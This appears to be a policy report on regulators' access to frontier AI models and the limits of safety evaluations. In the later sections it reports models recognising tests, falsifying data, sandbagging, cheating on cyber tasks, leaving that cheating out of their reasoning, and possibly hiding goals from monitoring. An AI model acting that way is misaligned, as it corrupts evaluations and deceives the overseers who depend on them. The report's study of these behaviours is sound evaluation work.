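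The EU may learn somewhat more, because the Code of Practice, which Anthropic signed, also covers models used inside a company. But the Code is voluntary, so a company could leave it, and it is uncertain how far the Commission could compel access to a model used only inside the company.

### Trust, law or an agreement between governments

Narayan defends access based on trust. In October he pointed to Britain's long relationship with the United States, and access did return about six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1. A company is also more likely to switch off its filters for a tester it trusts. But the British government had doubts about relying on goodwill. In August, before Anthropic withheld the model, the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the effects of losing access.

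Others want the law to guarantee access. The Commons business committee has called for statutory powers, and Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, argued that Europe should combine British expertise with the EU's enforcement powers. He praised Britain's quick response to Mythos Preview, which included a letter to business leaders two days after the institute published its results. But he noted that Britain could not have stopped a release. He also urged the Commission to copy how the institute recruits and pays specialists, since a right of access is little use without people who can run the tests.

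The events of 2026 only partly support the legal argument. A law would have strengthened ENISA's position in its long negotiation over scope. It would probably not have overcome the export controls, and it might not have secured Mythos 5.1 for Britain, because the US government, rather than the company, seems to have been the obstacle there.

That makes an agreement with Washington the most direct remedy, though the hardest to get. Burnham wants one set of global principles and standards for AI. Business Standard reported that Trump called the idea of worldwide regulation a "globalist scheme". In June, the Commission told the United States that security was a shared problem and that its measures should not discriminate against partners.

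A narrower deal might be easier to reach. The US official's stated aim was to secure American systems first, which requires a head start but not a permanent ban. The United States could, for example, examine a new model for ten working days, then let allied institutes test the same version before release. Developers would have to finish their models a little earlier, and a future administration could still abandon the arrangement.

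The understanding announced in October falls short of even that. When asked how long it would last, Narayan warned that Britain was relying on someone else's technology, then said recent conversations had made him very confident of testing the latest generation of models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. His announcement covered only the British institute, so ENISA would have to negotiate its own access to the next restricted model or ask the Commission to use its powers.

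## How much can a test result support?

A regulator can conclude much more from a model's success in a well-run test than from its failure. Success shows that the model can do the task under the test conditions, while failure shows only that it did not do the task with the instructions, tools and attempts used, and it might still succeed with others.

A single success can be enough to show that a model is capable of an attack. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that the British and American institutes examined together, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. NIST took this as a sign that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own. That conclusion is reasonable even though the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

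### What ten failures prove

Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at a cyber range. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would give such a result less than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.26

A model that succeeds in about a quarter of its attempts could therefore have failed all ten by bad luck. Statisticians call 26% the one-sided 95% upper bound. To bring the bound below 5%, the testers need 59 failures and no successes, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. The table uses GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and time on Zero Energy, $168 and 15.4 hours per run:

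| Claim about the true success rate | Failures needed, with no success | Cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 26% | 10 | $1,700 | 150 hours |
| Below 5% | 59 | $9,900 | 900 hours |
| Below 1% | 299 | $50,000 | 4,600 hours |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | $500,000 | 46,000 hours |

The 59 runs would take 38 days one after another, or about four days if the testers ran ten at a time. The actual time would probably be longer, because Astra's runs ended when it succeeded, while a failing model keeps going until its budget runs out.

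A government can afford to spend $9,900 on testing, but a success rate below 5% may not be very reassuring. An attacker with a 5% chance per attempt who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and at Astra's prices the 50 attempts would cost $8,400. The regulator has to consider the attacker's budget when choosing the rate.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, like throws of a die, but they share a model, instructions, software and faults. If a broken tool stops the first run, it probably stops the other 58 as well, and the 59 failures then provide little more evidence than one.

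Suppose an official thinks a model is as likely to have a dangerous ability as to lack it, and that there is a one in five chance that something in the set-up would hide the ability in every run. After the model fails 59 runs, or 5,000, the probability that it has the ability is still about one in six. More runs of the same test cannot reduce that probability further, but a test by a second team using its own software could.

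### Rare harms

Similar arithmetic applies to chatbots that occasionally give a harmful answer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a test that finds no harmful answers should shift the odds between a model giving them at a certain rate and at half that rate. If the higher rate is 1%, 138 harmless answers halve the odds that it is the true rate, and 458 cut them to a tenth. If the higher rate is one in 100,000, halving the odds takes about 139,000 harmless answers. A fixed set of questions could not provide that many under the limit of 100,000 that Kaur uses as an example of what is practical.

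Kaur was answering critics who consider safety benchmarks close to worthless. The calculation shows that they can still give good evidence about common harms.

Skilled testers can get more evidence from fewer attempts. Suppose a red team can get harmful instructions out of 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. For a harm with a rate of one in 1,000, an ordinary set of questions would need about 4,400 harmless answers to lower the odds as much. But if the team also succeeds against 90% of safe models, its failure gives no evidence about whether the new model is dangerous. A regulator should therefore ask how the method performs on models already known to be safe, because a simple success rate doesn't include this.

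### The budget is part of the score

The number of tokens a model is allowed to use can change a result more than the choice of model does. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of cyber task that the best models could complete 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

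More tokens raise scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the full paper behind part of that work, draws on tests of 12 models across seven benchmarks. Ten times the usual token budget raised scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by about 12 percentage points on average. An even larger increase added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, which tests medical advice.

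Scores also depended on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated attempts added 25 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, and nine when it did not. A test with feedback is a fair guide to hacking, because a hacker finds out at once whether a stolen password works. It is a weaker guide to medical diagnosis, because a doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis may not learn for weeks whether it was correct.

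McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of scores at different token budgets. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the last score is a minimum estimate of what the model can do. If it has levelled off, more tokens would probably add little, though better tools might still raise the score. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to work out the smallest budget that gives an informative result.

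### From a test network to a real one

An AI's success in a test also supports only limited conclusions, because a real target differs from a simulated one. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the Zero Energy result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

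Yet Help Net Security reports that he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves. Both statements can be true, because many real networks are less secure than the simulated one, and a claim about some networks needs far less evidence than a claim about all of them.

Using models on real systems can help narrow the gap between benchmark scores and practical ability. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions in which officials used frontier models to look for unknown flaws in the government's public code. The organisers ran the sessions because a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean that a model can find and fix real vulnerabilities.

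Some faults appear only after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model that relies on outdated information, and describes pre-deployment testing as inadequate for such faults. A regulator needs incident reports and monitoring to detect them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may change its behaviour when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors from the British institute, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Twelve models classified 746 records, some from tests and some from real use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would pick out the test 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Among models from the same company, the newest did best.

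The models in this study were answering a direct question about whether they were in a test. They might not think about this unless someone asks. If they do, they might behave well because they expect someone to check, or badly because they think nothing real is at stake.

Evidence is mixed on whether models' awareness of being tested changes their behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and another in which researchers changed a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal signals. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

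Regulators have already lost evidence because models seem to recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 for this reason. Apollo later found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol but recognised tests substantially more often, according to Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. Astra may be more honest, or it may just be better at noticing tests and behaving honestly during them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also found, in a controlled exercise, that testers cannot reliably tell when a model is underperforming on purpose.

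### When a model cheats

In July 2026 the British institute published a study of cheating in its cyber tests. It counted a model as cheating if it broke the rules of a task, or went outside the task's limits, to reach the goal by a shortcut. Nobody had told the models to cheat. A separate AI model read the record of each run, including the reasoning and the actions, and flagged any attempt. All five models cheated in some of their 475 runs each, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*:

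| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, chance alone could move each figure by about three points in either direction. The difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore be due to chance, while the difference between the top and bottom of the table is probably real. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes the rates as lower bounds because the institute's monitor may have missed some cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, and the institute suspects that each company's training methods strongly influence how often its models cheat.

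These rates count attempts to cheat, so they do not mean that 8% to 14% of the successes were false. But when a cheat works and goes undetected, a failure is counted as a success, and the score overstates what the model can do. A regulator should not accept a success as proof of an ability until someone has checked how the model achieved it.

The institute knows of no successful cheating that inflated its published capability results, though some may have gone unnoticed. Asking the model cannot replace reading the records, because the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

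In June, METR (2026) showed how much cheating can distort a score when it tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable, and used other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

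Other testers have the same problem. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,518 runs by 22 models on a public set of hacking challenges and concluded that cheating inflates reported pass rates far beyond the models' real ability.

Errors can also lower a score. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that staff found refusals and faults in tool use when they examined 6,390 test records. A model that refuses to attack a computer scores zero, as does a model that does not know how to attack it.

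### Can a test prove that something is absent?

Some safety claims are about what a model lacks, such as a hidden goal. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes the most serious objection to relying on tests for these claims. A model that hides a goal throughout a test leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so no amount of observing their behaviour can tell them apart.

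Their objection applies only to such claims. They accept that ordinary tests can show that an ability is present, or measure bias and robustness. They consider Singapore's AI Verify the best of seven governance schemes at matching its requirements to what testers can check. For hidden goals, they want laws to limit the weight given to behavioural tests, and they want testers to examine the inside of the model as well.

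Deception detectors are not yet accurate enough to settle whether a model is answering honestly. In experiments, they caught at least 95% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, they would still raise about ten false alarms for every deceptive answer they caught.

A May 2026 paper found that independent testers lacked the access to do this work. EU law has since removed part of that obstacle by allowing the Commission to demand a model's weights, though the Commission has not yet done so.

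Critics also point to gaps in what tests cover. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) analysed 194,955 benchmark questions and found none on the abilities most relevant to loss of human control. This gap is serious for a company that relies only on these benchmarks to comply with the AI Act, but less serious for testers who write their own tests, as the British institute did for self-replication. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues more moderately that tests of agents show the general direction of progress, but that the people who report them overstate the tests' precision.

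The evaluator METR wrote that testing before release cannot show whether a model has learned to avoid its developer's monitoring, because checking this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside companies and giving them the same access as staff who do similar work and a way to report serious concerns to the government.

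An evaluator can have access to a model without being independent of its developer. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. METR said it had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

### Who sets the threshold?

So far, companies have mostly chosen the thresholds used to make decisions from test scores. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for frontier models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Such policies typically name dangerous abilities that require stronger protections. The EU's Code of Practice also lets companies define the risk tiers, while the British committee wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable.

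GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in OpenAI's own framework, and the company delayed public access and added containment measures, according to Mathrubhumi (2026). Reaching the threshold led to precautions, but OpenAI also chose those precautions and decided when they were good enough to release the model.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a threshold can stop being decisive. One test of the model's ability to do AI research set the threshold at a 100-fold increase in a program's speed, and the model achieved a 427-fold increase with experimental software. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* criticises the company for then deciding mainly from a survey of 16 employees whether the model had crossed the company's limit for autonomous research. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that if a model passes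 every test for an ability, the company should either presume that the model has the ability or find better tests.

Anthropic acknowledged that it was in a "gray zone" where its tests could no longer rule out the risk. That is a fair description of the evidence, since a model can speed up one program without being able to do a researcher's whole job. But the employees who answered the survey worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model, and they answered after the formal tests had stopped giving a clear result.

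Regulators can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what each result will mean. According to UK AISI, France's AI evaluation institute advises testers to establish which decision a test will inform and for whom, and what result would change the next step. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) also recommends setting the standard of evidence before the test where possible.

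The threshold also needs a margin for error. Suppose a regulator wants strict controls on any model that can complete eight-hour hacking tasks, and a company reports a result of two hours, so the model seems to be at a quarter of the limit. If the company allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task, then going by the British institute's figures, a larger budget could raise the result to 14 hours. A fixed margin of, say, 50% would not be enough. The margin should be wide when results are still rising with budget or the testers had little access, and can be narrower when several teams with large budgets have found the same ceiling.

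### Evidence for release, restriction and recall

Regulators need stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* asks assessors to weigh both factors, and warns against averaging a serious weakness into a single risk score. A model might score 95% each for privacy, fairness and accuracy and also help a novice make a dangerous virus, so no average of these results should reassure a regulator.

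A regulator should need only moderate evidence to restrict a model temporarily. One verified case of the model succeeding at a very dangerous task could be enough, because the regulator can lift the restriction if later tests show that the safeguards work. A mistaken restriction would cause a delay for the company and its customers.

The case for releasing a model needs more evidence than the case against release, because it depends on what testers did not find. Results that show no problems should come from skilled testers with large budgets, and the regulator should also see tests of the version of the safeguards that customers will get. The standard should be higher still for open-weight models, because nobody can undo their release.

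Companies can combine different kinds of evidence in one argument. In a risk report that METR (2026) reviewed, Anthropic argued that it had found no sign of dangerous hidden goals in Claude Opus 4.6, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment, and that the model's limited abilities and the company's monitoring made serious harm very difficult. A reviewer should examine the second claim most closely, because if it is wrong, the failure to find hidden goals is very weak evidence that there are none.

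A recall affects people who already depend on the model, such as hospital staff who use it to summarise patient records, so the regulator should look for evidence from real use. A serious incident that testers can reproduce is strong evidence. If a fault appears only with the model's filters off, stronger filters or limited access may be a better remedy than withdrawal. In an emergency, a regulator may have to suspend the model first and complete the tests afterwards.

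Evaluators should also state when their conclusions stop being valid. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors report how much confidence their work justifies and the conditions under which their conclusions hold. For example, an auditor might clear one version of a model for use with its filters on and without internet access.
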